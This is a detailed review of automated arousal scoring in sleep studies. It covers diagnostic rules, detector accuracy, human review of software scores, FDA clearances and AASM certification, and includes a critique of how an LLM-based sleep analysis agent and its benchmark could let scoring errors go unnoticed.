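In December 2025, 18 organisations, including the AASM and the American Heart Association, asked Medicare to adopt the 3% rule. In their letter, published by the American Association for Respiratory Care (AARC, 2025), they cite the MERGE trial as evidence that patients who qualify only under the 3% rule are about as sleepy as others and benefit from treatment. They also say that 40% of such patients developed high blood pressure within five years. They give no figure for similar people without apnea, so the 40% figure does not show how much of the risk comes from the patients' breathing.

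There are also good arguments against counting arousals. Won and colleagues found no higher risk of cardiovascular disease in people who qualified only under the newer rule, although they had a higher risk of irregular heart rhythms. Counting arousals also makes the diagnosis depend on a judgment on which scorers often disagree, when it could otherwise be based on oximeter readings. And if two thirds of the people who are healthy under the older rule have apnea under the newer one, the newer rule diagnoses many people who may never need treatment.

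The sleepiness data are the most direct test of the arousal rule, and they give it little support. The study of 3,326 people used the Epworth scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where scores above 10 are usually taken as excessive sleepiness. People who qualified only under the 3% rule averaged 7.44, compared with 7.07 for those without apnea under either rule. Oxygen falls appear to account for all of this tiny difference. The 1,336 people who qualified through a 3-point oxygen fall averaged 7.72, which implies that the 911 who needed arousals to qualify averaged about 7.0, no higher than people without apnea.

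The study also reports that 23.3% of participants with excessive sleepiness would lose their diagnosis if arousals did not count. This may not be a strong argument for counting them. Those 911 people made up 27% of all participants, and if both percentages refer to the same group, sleepy people were no more likely than others to depend on arousals for their diagnosis. However, the averages could hide some patients whose sleepiness does come from arousals, and a questionnaire may miss impairment that people have got used to.

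### False and missed arousals do different harm

False arousals can lead to treatment that a patient doesn't need. CPAP is reversible, but it requires sleeping with a mask every night, and only 45.9% of the mild clinic patients were using it regularly after 90 days. Adherence was no lower among those with an AHI below 5 under either rule, so an AHI near 5 does not seem to predict who will find the treatment worthwhile.

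A false diagnosis can also end the search for the real cause of a patient's sleepiness, such as too little sleep, medication or narcolepsy. For people without symptoms, it may only add worry and cost. The atrial fibrillation patients had an average Epworth score of 6.3, well within the normal range, but more than three quarters had severe apnea when the scoring included arousals.

Missed arousals do the most harm to patients whose breathing disturbs their sleep without lowering their oxygen much. Malhotra and colleagues warn that such patients may be misdiagnosed with idiopathic hypersomnia (excessive sleepiness with no known cause) or chronic fatigue syndrome. Doctors might then prescribe stimulants while the breathing problem continues. This harm can last for years because a normal sleep study makes a repeat study less likely. Since most home tests record no EEG, Malhotra and colleagues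 recommend full polysomnography when a high-risk patient has a negative home test.

For a sleepy patient with an AHI just under 5, a missed arousal is probably worse than a false one, because a trial of CPAP is easy to stop. A false arousal may be worse for a patient who has no symptoms and an AHI near the cutoff for severe apnea, so a detector that uses the same detection threshold for everyone cannot suit both patients.

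### What arousal counts predict

Arousal counts are only weakly linked to sleepiness. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues found that the average time to fall asleep on the daytime nap test differed by 40 seconds for each doubling of the arousal index. Doctors usually regard an average of 8 minutes or less as abnormal, so a 40-second difference would move few people across that threshold. If the relationship holds for small changes, an index that is 25% too high would correspond to a difference of about 13 seconds.

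Research on mortality often uses arousal burden, the share of sleep time that arousals take up, rather than the number of arousals. Shahrbabaki, Linz and colleagues (2021) studied about 8,000 adults from three US cohorts and found that women with a higher arousal burden were more likely to die during follow-up, especially from cardiovascular disease. The results for men were less consistent. Poor health can also cause arousals, so the finding does not show that preventing them would lengthen life.

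Arousal burden depends on when each arousal starts and ends, and detectors and scorers often mark these times differently. The typical arousal marked by humans in the ten-scorer recordings lasts 6.9 seconds, and the typical one marked by Pitkänen and colleagues' detector lasts 9 seconds. At 20 arousals an hour, these durations give burdens of 3.8% and 5.0%. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for the arousal index but still put people in the wrong risk group for arousal burden.

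### How exact the count must be

A rough count of arousals is enough for many patients. Punjabi and colleagues found that two scorers agreed almost perfectly on the AHI under both rules, with an ICC above 0.98, but less well on arousals. They define hypopneas by drops in oxygen alone in their methods section but also mention arousals in their results, so it is unclear how much the study tests the arousal rule. Still, close agreement on the AHI makes sense in a group where most events count without an arousal.

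*Modified scoring criteria to improve the accuracy* (2026), a study of home sleep tests, treats a change of 2.5 events per hour as diagnostically significant, partly because smaller changes could come from disagreement between scorers. In a six-hour night, that is 15 hypopneas. Fifteen wrongly scored hypopneas would not change the severity category of a patient with an AHI of 40, but six would be enough to change it for the patient in the example, whose AHI is 14.0.

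The required accuracy depends on how close a patient is to a threshold, so the average error across all patients is a poor guide to it. Near a threshold, even a perfect count would not settle the diagnosis, because breathing varies from night to night. An AHI of 14.8 and one of 15.3 should therefore lead to the same conversation with the patient. Sleep Review's *Study Challenges Reliance on Single-Night Sleep Tests for OSA* (2026) reports on research from Flinders University in Australia suggesting that one night may not be enough for an accurate diagnosis.

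A report would be more useful if it stated how many hypopneas counted only because of an arousal. In the example, a doctor who read "15.3, including 14 events confirmed only by arousal" would know that the severity category depends on the arousal marks, and a reviewer would have 14 events to check.

### When a language model writes the report

Some newer systems add another step between the arousal marks and the reader. *BrainAgent* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a user types a request, such as to assess a patient's risk of insomnia caused by anxiety. A supervising language model divides the work between a sleep agent and an emotion agent, which run analysis programs and write up the results. The supervisor then combines these results into a final answer.

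The sleep agent's arousal detector needs the sleep stages, and its risk assessment needs the stages plus detected arousals, spindles and K-complexes. The risk assessment covers insomnia, apnea, narcolepsy, a lack of deep sleep and neurodegeneration. None of the listed programs detects breathing events or drops in oxygen, so the system appears to estimate apnea risk without the signals that define apnea. This would give arousals far more weight than they have in an AHI.

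Zhou and colleagues checked the system's output on five people. The system underestimated sleep efficiency, the share of the recording spent asleep, in all of them, by 6 to 15 percentage points. In the worst case it estimated 59.8% instead of 74.6%, so it missed a fifth of the person's sleep.

Suppose the same staging error occurs in a patient with 90 arousals in 6 hours of sleep, an index of 15 per hour. The system now counts only 4.8 hours of sleep. If muscle activity in the EEG also produces 30 false arousals, and all 120 marks fall within the remaining sleep, the index rises to 25. The sleep agent might then describe the patient's sleep as fragmented. Part of the supervisor's task is to look for causes across the two agents' reports, and Zhou and colleagues give the example of linking fragmented sleep to signs of anxiety to diagnose anxiety-induced insomnia. The supervisor could therefore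 give a psychological explanation for a result produced by a staging error and muscle activity.

Several design choices make such an error hard to notice. The supervisor has no analysis programs, so it cannot check the signals. The sleep agent has instructions to summarize technical details in plain language, which can remove numbers that would look suspicious. The system has a program for checking signal quality but runs it only if the user asks.

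The main benchmark would not reveal the error either. It counted each of its 60 tasks as complete if the system ran without crashing and used every required program. The best language model completed 90% of them. A run with a badly wrong arousal count would pass as long as the arousal detector had run. The separate check of output quality covered nine kinds of task, such as measuring alpha activity and sleep efficiency, but none involved arousals or the risk assessment. A more capable language model might complete more tasks, but it would still base its writing on the detector's arousal count.

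## Human review of automated scores

An arousal error reaches the diagnosis only if nobody corrects it first. The chance of a correction depends on who looks at the recording and how much of it they see:

| Arrangement | False arousals | Missed arousals | Wrong sleep stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technologist checks the whole recording and corrects the marks | Visible as marks on the trace | Visible only to someone who searches the unmarked sleep | Visible in every epoch |
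| A technologist checks only the passages that the software flags as uncertain | Visible if flagged | Visible if flagged | Visible if flagged |
| A physician reads the finished report | Hidden, unless the index looks implausible | Hidden, unless the index looks implausible | Hidden, unless the sleep times contradict the patient's account |

False marks are quick to delete, but finding missed arousals means searching the whole night. A technologist in a hurry may therefore check the marks and skip the search, which can make the arousal index worse. Take the earlier patient with 140 arousals in 7 hours of sleep, and a detector with the precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.82 that Pitkänen and colleagues measured on MESA:

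| | Marks | False | Missed | Arousal index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 159 | 44 | 25 | 22.7 |
| After the technologist deletes every false mark | 115 | 0 | 25 | 16.4 |
| After the technologist also finds every missed arousal | 140 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |

Removing the false marks changes the arousal index from 2.7 too high to 3.6 too low, because they had been offsetting the missed arousals. A laboratory that reviews only the marks therefore needs a threshold that favours recall, as Kraft and colleagues recommend.

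### Twelve scorers with and without software

*Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022) is the most detailed test of full correction. Twelve experienced technicians from one sleep centre in The Hague scored 20 recordings, five for each of four tasks. They first scored them entirely by hand, then scored them again at least four months later by correcting automatic marks. In between, each technician scored about 70 other recordings in routine work, and nobody told them they would score the study recordings again.

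In the arousal task, the scorers also received the sleep stages from routine care and could not change them, so disagreement about staging could not affect the arousal results.

| Task | Median minutes, by hand | Median minutes, with software | Median kappa, by hand | Median kappa, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousals | 27.5 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Breathing events | 23.8 | 14.6 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
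| Sleep stages | 32.6 | 24.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Leg movements | 44.5 | 18.5 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The kappas measure agreement between pairs of scorers, in half-second steps for events and 30-second epochs for stages. The ICC for the arousal index rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but with only five recordings the difference was not statistically significant.

Software saved less time on arousals than on any other task. The median total for all four tasks fell from 135 minutes to 81, and arousals accounted for only about 6 minutes of that reduction. A likely reason is that scorers must still search for arousals the software missed. Leg movements stand out more clearly from their background, so a scorer can confirm the automatic marks quickly.

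The p-value for the rise in the arousal kappa (below 0.0001) overstates the evidence, because the 330 comparisons in the test are not independent. They come from 66 pairs of scorers on each of five recordings, and every scorer appears in 11 of the 66 pairs. All scorers also worked by hand first and with software second, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman acknowledge that a random order would have been better.

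The researchers ran the software on 2,801 recordings from 2019 and ranked them by how well the software's scores agreed with the routine scoring. For each task, they took five recordings spread between the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles. This prevented them from picking easy cases, but it also excluded the recordings on which the software did worst, where a reviewer would have the most to correct.

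Routine work may also give scorers less time for arousals than the study did. The five arousal recordings had a median arousal index of 9.6 when scored in routine care and 17.6 when the twelve technicians scored them by hand with nothing else to mark. Different people may have done the routine scoring, but a gap this large suggests that technicians find more arousals when they can concentrate on them. A busy reviewer may therefore search less thoroughly than these twelve did.

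Choo and colleagues had research assistants time technologists as they scored complete sleep studies at the hospital in Singapore. The technologists needed an average of 70.7 minutes to score a recording by hand and 32.1 minutes to review the software's scoring thoroughly. At 750 patients a year, the hospital would save about 480 hours, or a quarter of one full-time post.

### Agreement without accuracy

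Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman conclude that software assistance improves the quality of diagnosis because scorers agree more. But all the scorers in the assisted round started from the same marks, so they would have agreed more even if those marks were wrong.

Suppose software marks 100 arousals, 20 of which are actually muscle activity. Two scorers each delete five of those 20, with no overlap between their deletions. Each scorer now has 95 marks, 90 of which appear in both scorings. Their F1 score with each other is high, at 0.95, even though 15 of each scorer's marks are still false.

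The breathing task in The Hague shows how much a shared starting point can change a result. Twelve people scored the same five nights by hand and with software. Their median count of oxygen falls per hour of sleep rose from 6.5 by hand to 12.0 with software, and their agreement (ICC) rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The higher count may well be more accurate, since a computer can measure small falls that people overlook. However, the ICC would have risen in the same way if the software had marked too many.

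The median arousal index was 17.6 when scored by hand and 18.4 with software. The software therefore had little effect on the count, but it could still have influenced which events the scorers marked.

To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare both rounds with a reference score from people who had never seen the automatic marks. Choo and colleagues came closer to this, because an outside company had scored the same 86 recordings by hand. The hospital's technologists changed 11.6% of the software's sleep stages during their review, but agreement with the outside company fell from 79.6% to 78.4% of epochs.

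The review had a much larger effect on arousals. The ICC between the software's arousal counts and the average of the two human scorings was 0.46 before the review and 0.89 after it. However, half of that average came from the same group of hospital technologists who did the review, so part of the gain must come from reviewers changing the counts to fit their own group's habits. Before any review, the software's counts already agreed fairly well with the outside company's (ICC 0.74), but the study includes no comparison of the reviewed counts with the company's alone. It is therefore unclear whether the review made the counts more accurate or only more like the hospital's.

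### Do reviewers accept too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have rejected it. In sleep scoring, the most direct evidence comes from *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* (Holm, Jouan and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with three technologists about correcting automatic sleep stages. One was concerned that a suggested stage might slightly shift their choice. Another said, "Maybe I had an unconscious bias to lean toward" the suggestion. These comments show that some technologists are concerned about the bias, but not how often a suggestion changes a score.

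The scoring studies rule out wholesale acceptance of the automatic scores. If the twelve scorers in The Hague had accepted every automatic arousal, their kappa would have been 1, not 0.65. The reviewers in Singapore also changed the arousal counts substantially. But a scorer can delete the obvious mistakes and still accept the doubtful marks. This is a particular risk with arousals, because the scoring rule sets no threshold for how abrupt a change must be. A scorer who can't decide will probably leave the trace as it is, keeping doubtful marks and adding none where the software may have missed an arousal.

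Very high agreement after a review is also hard to interpret. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman discuss a 2010 study of Somnolyzer by Anderer and colleagues, in which two experts changed an average of only 4% of the automatic sleep stages and their kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.99. This could mean that the automatic stages were very accurate or that the experts were reluctant to overrule them.

Reviewers can also trust software too little. The many staging changes in Singapore took time but did not improve agreement with the outside company. One technologist told Holm and colleagues that the algorithm was "not good enough", while another suggested that it might already be as accurate as people.

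Researchers could measure automation bias directly by taking recordings with arousals that an expert panel had agreed on, adding some false marks and removing some correct ones. Scorers would review these altered recordings and score others from scratch, in random order. If they accepted false marks more often than they made the same mistakes unaided, the difference would be automation bias. None of these sleep studies did this, so they do not show how large the bias is for arousals.

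### Automatic marks in the ten-scorer recordings

The Sleep Revolution project's ten-scorer recordings are among the best available tests of a detector, but their scores were not fully independent of software. In the arousal study by Pitkänen and colleagues, scorers could run an automatic analysis, which also marked arousals, before correcting the result by hand. In the breathing study, Pitkänen and colleagues state that the scorers did run it. The stated aim in both papers was to copy everyday clinical practice. Nikkonen and colleagues, who report on the sleep stages, describe the same recordings as "manually scored" and do not mention automatic marks.

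Shared starting marks usually raise agreement, so ten scorers working from an unmarked trace might have agreed even less than the reported kappa of 0.40. The automatic marks could also have lowered agreement if some scorers used them and others did not. Kappa was so low that the scorers cannot all have left the automatic marks unchanged.

The majority score needs more caution because the scorers edited automatic marks from the Noxturnal scoring software. One of these marks could enter the score if five of the ten scorers failed to delete it, and an arousal that the software missed could stay out if most scorers did not search for it. These errors would favour any detector that makes similar mistakes, so the recordings are a poor test of Noxturnal itself.

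The problem is smaller for the detector that Pitkänen and colleagues published in 2026, because they trained it on MESA rather than these marks. Shared marks would have raised the scorers' agreement with one another more than their agreement with the detector, which probably made it harder for the detector to compare well with human scorers. The majority score is still a useful record of what experts accept in normal practice, but it does not show what they would have found without help.

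### Checking only the uncertain passages

Full review takes time even when most of the software's output is correct. Alternatively, the software can flag the passages with the least certain scores, and the technologist can check only those. How well this works depends largely on how the software measures uncertainty.

Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, describe a program for sleep staging called aSAGA. For every 30-second epoch, a neural network calculates a probability for each of the five stages. It does this separately for each EEG and eye channel, and the program averages the results. Rusanen and colleagues compared five ways of turning these probabilities into a measure of uncertainty. One of them is the coefficient of unalikeability:

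U = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

If one stage has a probability of 1, U is 0. The more evenly the probability is spread over several stages, the higher U becomes. In one of their tests, the program flagged an epoch as a "grey area" if U was above 0.6:

| Probabilities | U | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| N2 0.9, N1 0.1 | 0.18 | No |
| N2 0.5, N3 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| Wake 0.4, N1 0.3, N2 0.3 | 0.66 | Yes |

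The second row shows a weakness of this threshold. An epoch that is equally likely to be N2 or N3 has the most uncertainty possible between two stages, but its U is only 0.5. The program flags an epoch only if at least three stages are plausible.

Rusanen and colleagues tested the program on 50 home recordings made with forehead sensors that people attached themselves. Ten experts had scored each recording, again starting from an automatic analysis. The program flagged a median of 10.3% of epochs, or about 87 in a seven-hour night. The researchers also applied the formula to the experts' scores, using the share of experts who chose each stage as its probability. By this measure, the experts were badly divided on a median of 2.4% of epochs.

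The program flagged 61% of the epochs that divided the experts most when at least one expert had also labelled the stage as uncertain, and 54% when none had. A technologist who checked only the flagged passages would therefore miss about four in ten of these epochs.

Flagging more epochs for review catches more errors but saves less time. On 56 recordings of people with sleep apnea, the program agreed with the majority of five scorers on 82% of epochs. The researchers treated the most uncertain 40% of epochs as grey areas, which contained over 80% of the disagreements. At these rates, in a night of 840 epochs, a technologist would check 336 and could correct more than 120 of about 150 disagreements, leaving up to 30 in the unchecked epochs.

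### The multicentre platform

Holm and colleagues built this program into a web platform for the Sleep Revolution project. Sleep centres upload recordings, and the platform returns each night's automatically scored sleep stages, with gaps where the program's staging is uncertain. A second algorithm chooses the gaps by grouping epochs according to their stage probabilities. The researchers adjusted its threshold on a technologist's advice to avoid showing too many gaps.

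Three technologists tested the platform on ten of the home recordings. For half of them, each technologist started from a standard commercial program's scores and reviewed every epoch. For the other half, they started from aSAGA's scores and reviewed only the gaps. Kappa measures how well their final sleep stages agreed with those of the ten earlier experts:

| Technologist | Mean minutes, every epoch | Mean minutes, gaps only | Kappa, every epoch | Kappa, gaps only |
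|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, experienced | 30 | 21 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2, experienced | 37 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 3, less experienced | 111 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The two experienced technologists saved about 10 minutes per recording, and the less experienced one saved 65 minutes. Holm and colleagues report savings of 16 and 4 minutes for the experienced technologists because they compare each one's time with the other's on the same recordings. Neither method is reliable with five recordings per condition, and the technologists also timed themselves.

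Agreement rose clearly for only one of the three technologists. Technologist 3's agreement rose within the gaps, from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.77, but fell over the whole night, perhaps because the recordings were harder. The two conditions also used different staging programs, so the test can't separate the effect of the gaps from the quality of the automatic stages. Since both conditions began with automatic scores, the times don't show how much time the platform saves compared with scoring by hand.

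This evidence covers sleep staging only. The technologists also scored arousals, but Holm and colleagues report agreement only for the stages, and the gaps depend entirely on stage probabilities. An epoch can contain an arousal and still be clearly N2. The platform would not flag that epoch, even if an arousal mark in it was false or missing.

Arousals would need their own rule for flagging. The threshold of 0.6 could not work, because a detector that chooses between "arousal" and "no arousal" never has a U above 0.5. A simpler method would be to flag events with probabilities near 0.5. Suppose a detector counts events above 0.5 as arousals, and a technologist checks everything from 0.3 to 0.7. In the earlier example with nine possible arousals, six fall within that range, including both of the detector's errors (a missed arousal at 0.32 and a false one at 0.70).

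This approach is plausible because the 2026 detector's confidence rises with the number of scorers who agree, but Pitkänen and colleagues did not test it in a review. It would miss errors that the detector makes with high confidence, such as mistaking a burst of muscle activity for fast EEG. If a patient's AHI is close to a threshold, a laboratory could therefore also flag the hypopneas that counted only because of an arousal, and the stretches of shallow breathing that did not count only because the detector found no arousal.

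### What remains for the physician

Regulators and professional bodies set the formal duties of review, but some decisions depend on information that is not available to the software or the technologist. The physician knows the patient's symptoms, medication and other illnesses, and has to decide whether the sleep study explains the symptoms. The arousal index is not enough to decide this, because a patient with a high index may be tired for another reason, and one with a normal index may still have a sleep disorder.

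The physician also has to decide whether the recording is good enough to answer the clinical question. If a patient with severe sleepiness has an AHI of 4.5, the physician can't tell from the finished report whether the software missed the few arousals that would have raised it to 5. To check, the physician can open the traces or ask a technologist to search the stretches of shallow breathing.

To judge when this is necessary, the physician needs to know how the score was produced. "Reviewed by a technologist" could mean that someone read the whole night's recording, deleted a few false marks or looked only at flagged passages. The report would make this clear if it named the software and the parts a person had checked. Penzel and Salanitro argue that automated scores should complement rather than replace expert judgment until stronger evidence links the scores to decisions about diagnosis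 and treatment.

### Will scorers lose their skill?

Holm and colleagues describe how automation can turn professionals from producers of results into auditors who correct them. In arousal scoring, the worry is that technologists who mostly confirm or delete the software's marks get little practice at finding arousals in an unmarked trace. Reviewers need that skill to catch what the software missed, and new technologists might never learn it properly.

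Penzel and Salanitro argue that automated scoring gives technologists more time for signal quality and patients, and this applies to arousals too. A technologist who fixes a loose electrode during the night prevents errors that later review could not fully correct, and recognising muscle activity in the EEG is part of scoring arousals well. But their argument is mainly about using technologists' time well, and checking for artefacts gives little practice in deciding whether a faint change in genuine EEG is abrupt enough to count as an arousal.

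Holm and colleagues also suggest that flagged passages could speed up the training of new technologists, because their least experienced participant saved the most time and agreed better with the experts within the gaps. They did not test whether that person later scored better without help, so the improvement may have come from the software's suggestions rather than learning.

A laboratory can protect technologists' scoring skill by having each of them regularly score a few recordings from scratch, with the automatic marks hidden. At the speeds measured in Singapore, scoring one recording a month this way would take each technologist about 39 minutes longer than reviewing its automatic marks. The laboratory would also gain a small set of scores that the software had not influenced.

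## Regulatory clearance and professional certification

In the United States, software that scores sleep studies is a medical device, and a company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it to clinics. The FDA places this software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, under the product code OLZ. RegDataLab's *OLZ — Automatic Event Detection Software For Polysomnograph With Electroencephalograph* reproduces the code's definition, which covers software that marks sleep recordings automatically and calculates simple measures from the marks. The definition ends with the condition "All output subject to verification by qualified user".

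Companies obtain clearance through a 510(k) submission, in which they must show that their product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a product already legally on the market. The two products must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The company doesn't have to show that patients benefit or that the software reaches a fixed level of accuracy. Innolitics' *OLZ · Automatic Event Detection Software For Polysomnograph With Electroencephalograph* lists 36 clearances under this product code, the latest from March 2026, and at least one more followed in June.

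### How one product becomes the yardstick for the next

EnsoSleep, made by the Wisconsin company EnsoData, is a good example because the FDA has cleared it twice under this code. The company writes the summary that the FDA publishes with each clearance. In the 2017 summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, EnsoData names another program, Sleep Profiler, as the predicate. Sleep Profiler's submission contained no arousal results, so EnsoData took its arousal benchmark from a third program, MICHELE.

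These summaries report agreement by 30-second epoch. Positive agreement is recall, and negative agreement is the share of arousal-free epochs that the software left unmarked. EnsoSleep reached 66% positive and 90% negative agreement, compared with 60.0% and 94.1% for its benchmark, MICHELE. EnsoSleep therefore found more arousals and raised more false alarms. EnsoData accepted results up to 10 percentage points below the benchmark, so EnsoSleep's lower negative agreement was within the accepted margin.

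The 2021 version was benchmarked against the 2017 version, again with a tolerance of about 10 points. In principle, each new product could be 9 points worse than the last and still pass, so positive agreement could fall from 66% to 57% and then 48%. So far it has risen instead, reaching 73.6% in adults with the 2021 version. But the tolerance is not based on what patients need. One extra false alarm in every ten arousal-free epochs would add as many as 12 false marks per hour.

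### The arousal figures

Three other summaries are useful for comparison with the two for EnsoSleep. Innolitics has the 2020 summary for Sleepware G3, the Philips program that can run Somnolyzer. The other two are the FDA's 2025 summary for DeepRESP 2.0, a cloud program from Nox Medical, and its 2026 summary for SOMNUM 3.0, a program from the Korean company Honeynaps.

| Product | Test recordings | Reference score | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Cleared ages for automatic scoring |
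|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsoSleep, 2017 | 72 adults | 2 of 3 technologists | 66% | 90% | Adults |
| EnsoSleep, 2021 | 100 adults | 2 of 3 technologists | 73.6% | 95.6% | 13 and over |
| EnsoSleep, 2021 | 47 people aged 13 to 17 | 2 of 3 technologists | 78.6% | 97.0% | 13 and over |
| Sleepware G3 with Somnolyzer, 2020 | 1,204 files in five studies | Expert technologists | Not given | Not given | 18 and over for Somnolyzer |
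| DeepRESP 2.0, 2025 | 4,030 | Routine clinical scoring | 62.1% | 89.1% | 18 and over |
| SOMNUM 3.0, 2026 | 100 adults | 2 of 3 technologists | 83.8% | 99.4% | Adults |

Since most epochs contain no arousal, even a negative agreement of 90% allows many false marks. The EnsoSleep summaries give the number of arousal epochs in the reference, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many marks were correct:

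| | Arousal epochs in the reference | Epochs the software marked | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, adults | 7,686 | 10,300 | 5,100 (49%) |
| 2021, adults | 9,047 | 10,000 | 6,700 (67%) |
| 2021, ages 13 to 17 | 3,018 | 3,400 | 2,400 (69%) |

About half the epochs that the 2017 version marked as having an arousal had none in the majority score. The 2021 version did much better, and its total was only about 10% too high in adults. EnsoData tested the two versions on different patients, which may explain some of the improvement.

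EnsoData calls the improvement statistically significant, but the summary in Innolitics deserves some caution on this point. The 95% confidence interval for positive agreement ran from 61% to 71% in 2017, but only from 72.7% to 74.5% in 2021, although the number of arousal epochs was similar. Treating all 9,047 epochs as independent would give the narrow interval, but they are not independent, because epochs from one patient share the same EEG, equipment and scorers. If the 2021 interval were as wide as the one from 2017, it would run from about 69% to 79% and overlap with the old result. The gain in negative agreement, from 90% to 95.6%, is large enough that it would probably still be significant with a wider interval.

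SOMNUM has the best figures in the table. Its summary is also the only one of the five that gives limits for the arousal index, from 3 per hour too low to 1.5 per hour too high. These are much narrower than Kaneda and colleagues' limits, which were about 15 per hour in either direction.

However, the patients in the SOMNUM test had surprisingly few arousals. The three agreement figures are consistent only if about 4% of epochs contained an arousal, or roughly five epochs per hour of recording, compared with 11% of epochs in EnsoSleep's 2021 adult sample. Yet the apnea results imply that 58 of the 100 patients had an AHI of at least 15. Perhaps the three technologists marked few arousals, or often marked different ones, so that few were marked by a majority. Few arousals leave less room for errors in the index, which helps explain the narrow limits, though probably not fully.

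The low rate of arousals also inflates SOMNUM's overall agreement of 98.7%, because a program that never marked an arousal would have reached about 96%. According to Innolitics, the version that the FDA cleared in 2023 had an overall agreement of 82.5% on 48 recordings. Comparing the two percentages can't show whether SOMNUM improved unless arousals were equally common in both samples.

The three technologists reached no consensus in 2.1% of epochs, mostly in N1, and the reported results cover only the epochs where they did. Honeynaps acknowledges that its estimates may therefore be too optimistic for ambiguous sleep stages. The summary is also inconsistent about the 48 recordings in a second, smaller study, describing them first as 24 Korean and 24 American, and a few lines later as coming from three laboratories in South Korea.

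DeepRESP has the lowest positive agreement and the largest test. Nox Medical compared it with US clinics' routine scoring, so each clinic's habits and mistakes count as errors by the software more than they would with a majority score. The difference between 62.1% and 83.8% is therefore weak evidence of which program a clinic should prefer.

DeepRESP can also score arousals without EEG. In the summary, positive agreement without EEG was 64.0% on 5,771 recordings, slightly higher than with EEG on the 4,030 recordings. The two sets of recordings differ, so this does not mean that EEG is useless. The reason may be that routine scorers most reliably mark the arousals that follow breathing events, and that a program can find many of those from breathing alone.

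### "Non-inferior" to whom?

The Sleepware summary states that four studies found Somnolyzer non-inferior to human scoring for the arousal index, but it contains no arousal percentages. It does describe how Philips set the non-inferiority margin, which Ross and colleagues left out when they cited this result. Philips set it at the lower end of the agreement it had observed between expert technologists, so Somnolyzer had to agree with experts about as well as the experts who agreed least with each other. That can be a lenient test for arousals, and nobody outside the company can tell how lenient it was without the actual figures.

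Philips used the result to change what it may claim about Somnolyzer. The summary now states that the product's scores "do not require review by a lab technician" and are ready for a physician to review and interpret. It still requires a qualified user to verify all output. Both can be true if the physician is the qualified user, but the physician then has to do the checking that the technologist used to do.

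None of the five summaries defines how thorough verification has to be. The EnsoSleep summary requires "a qualified clinician", the DeepRESP summary "a medical professional", and the SOMNUM summary physician supervision. A laboratory where a technologist searches the whole night's recording and one where a physician glances at the index could both argue that they comply.

Verification has also become more important as the software does more of the scoring. The 2017 clearance for EnsoSleep required a person to mark hypopneas. The comparison of the two versions in Innolitics shows that the 2021 version detects them automatically. If it applies the 3% rule in full, it can now score shallow breathing as a hypopnea because of a false arousal, before anyone has looked at the recording.

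### Gaps in the public evidence

Most of these summaries don't show how wrong one patient's arousal index might be. The EnsoSleep summaries pool all patients' epochs, which can hide very poor results in a few people. The 2021 version also classifies arousals as related to breathing effort, related to limb movement, or spontaneous, but there are no separate results for the last two types. Human scorers agree least on spontaneous arousals.

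The summaries don't report how well the individual technologists agreed with the majority, so it is unclear whether 73.6% is better or worse than a typical technologist would achieve on the same nights. None of the companies tested the results after a human had reviewed the marks, although review is a condition of use.

The evidence also doesn't always cover every use the clearance allows. EnsoSleep is cleared to analyse adult home sleep tests, but its arousal figures come from full polysomnography at sleep facilities. Nox Medical lowered DeepRESP's minimum age from 22 to 18 after comparing how well the program classified apnea severity across age groups, but the summary gives no arousal results by age. The summary advises medical professionals to judge for themselves whether the output is reliable in rare diseases, which may be underrepresented in the data.

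None of these clearances permits automatic arousal scoring for children over the age of one and under 13. Clinics may also use Sleepware G3's own scoring algorithms for infants up to the age of one, but Somnolyzer is for adults only, and the summary gives no arousal results for infants. An AASM news item gives 22 as the minimum age for SOMNUM 3.0, whereas the indications in the FDA document mention only adult patients. Because the meaning of "adult" can vary, a laboratory that sees 19-year-olds should ask the manufacturer whether the clearance covers them.

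### AASM certification

The AASM has criticized this evidence. Its *Autoscoring Certification Program* describes the 510(k) process as "focusing on comparison rather than validation" and points out that applications tend to rely on the company's own data, which can include small samples, routine cases and bench tests.

The criticism is partly fair. EnsoData's first arousal figures came from 72 people, and a company that selects its own test recordings has many chances to make the test easier, even unintentionally. But the summaries include validation against human scorers, and DeepRESP's 4,030 recordings are far more than the AASM uses. The stronger objection is that each company picks its own patients, reference score and benchmark, so their results cannot be compared. The AASM's program, which opened in April 2026, addresses this problem by testing every product on the same recordings.

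AASM's certification test uses more than 140 adult sleep studies from accredited sleep centres, and a panel of 14 registered technologists supplies the reference scores. A company can apply for full certification or for any of four parts: sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements. Good staging therefore can't make up for poor arousal detection. According to AASM's announcement, the software must be able to score raw, unscored recordings of a whole night. It must also have 510(k) clearance or a submission in progress, so certification does not replace clearance.

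EnsoSleep version 8.3 is the only product on the AASM's list, with full certification, including arousals, from October 2026 to October 2029. The list shows only successful applicants and the program is still new, so a product's absence doesn't mean that it failed. Philips and the German company SOMNOmedics took part in an earlier pilot, but the pilot tested only sleep staging, so it provides no evidence about their arousal scoring.

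The AASM has not made the pass marks public. On its page, it promises performance "comparable to manual scoring by humans" and refers questions about the standards to an email address. For arousals, "comparable" is ambiguous because human scorers differ so widely. It could mean that the software agrees with a scorer as well as a typical pair of scorers agree with each other, or only that its agreement falls within the range for all pairs, which almost any working detector would achieve. The page also doesn't include results for EnsoSleep, the number of technologists, out of 14, who scored each recording, or the method the AASM used to combine their scoring.

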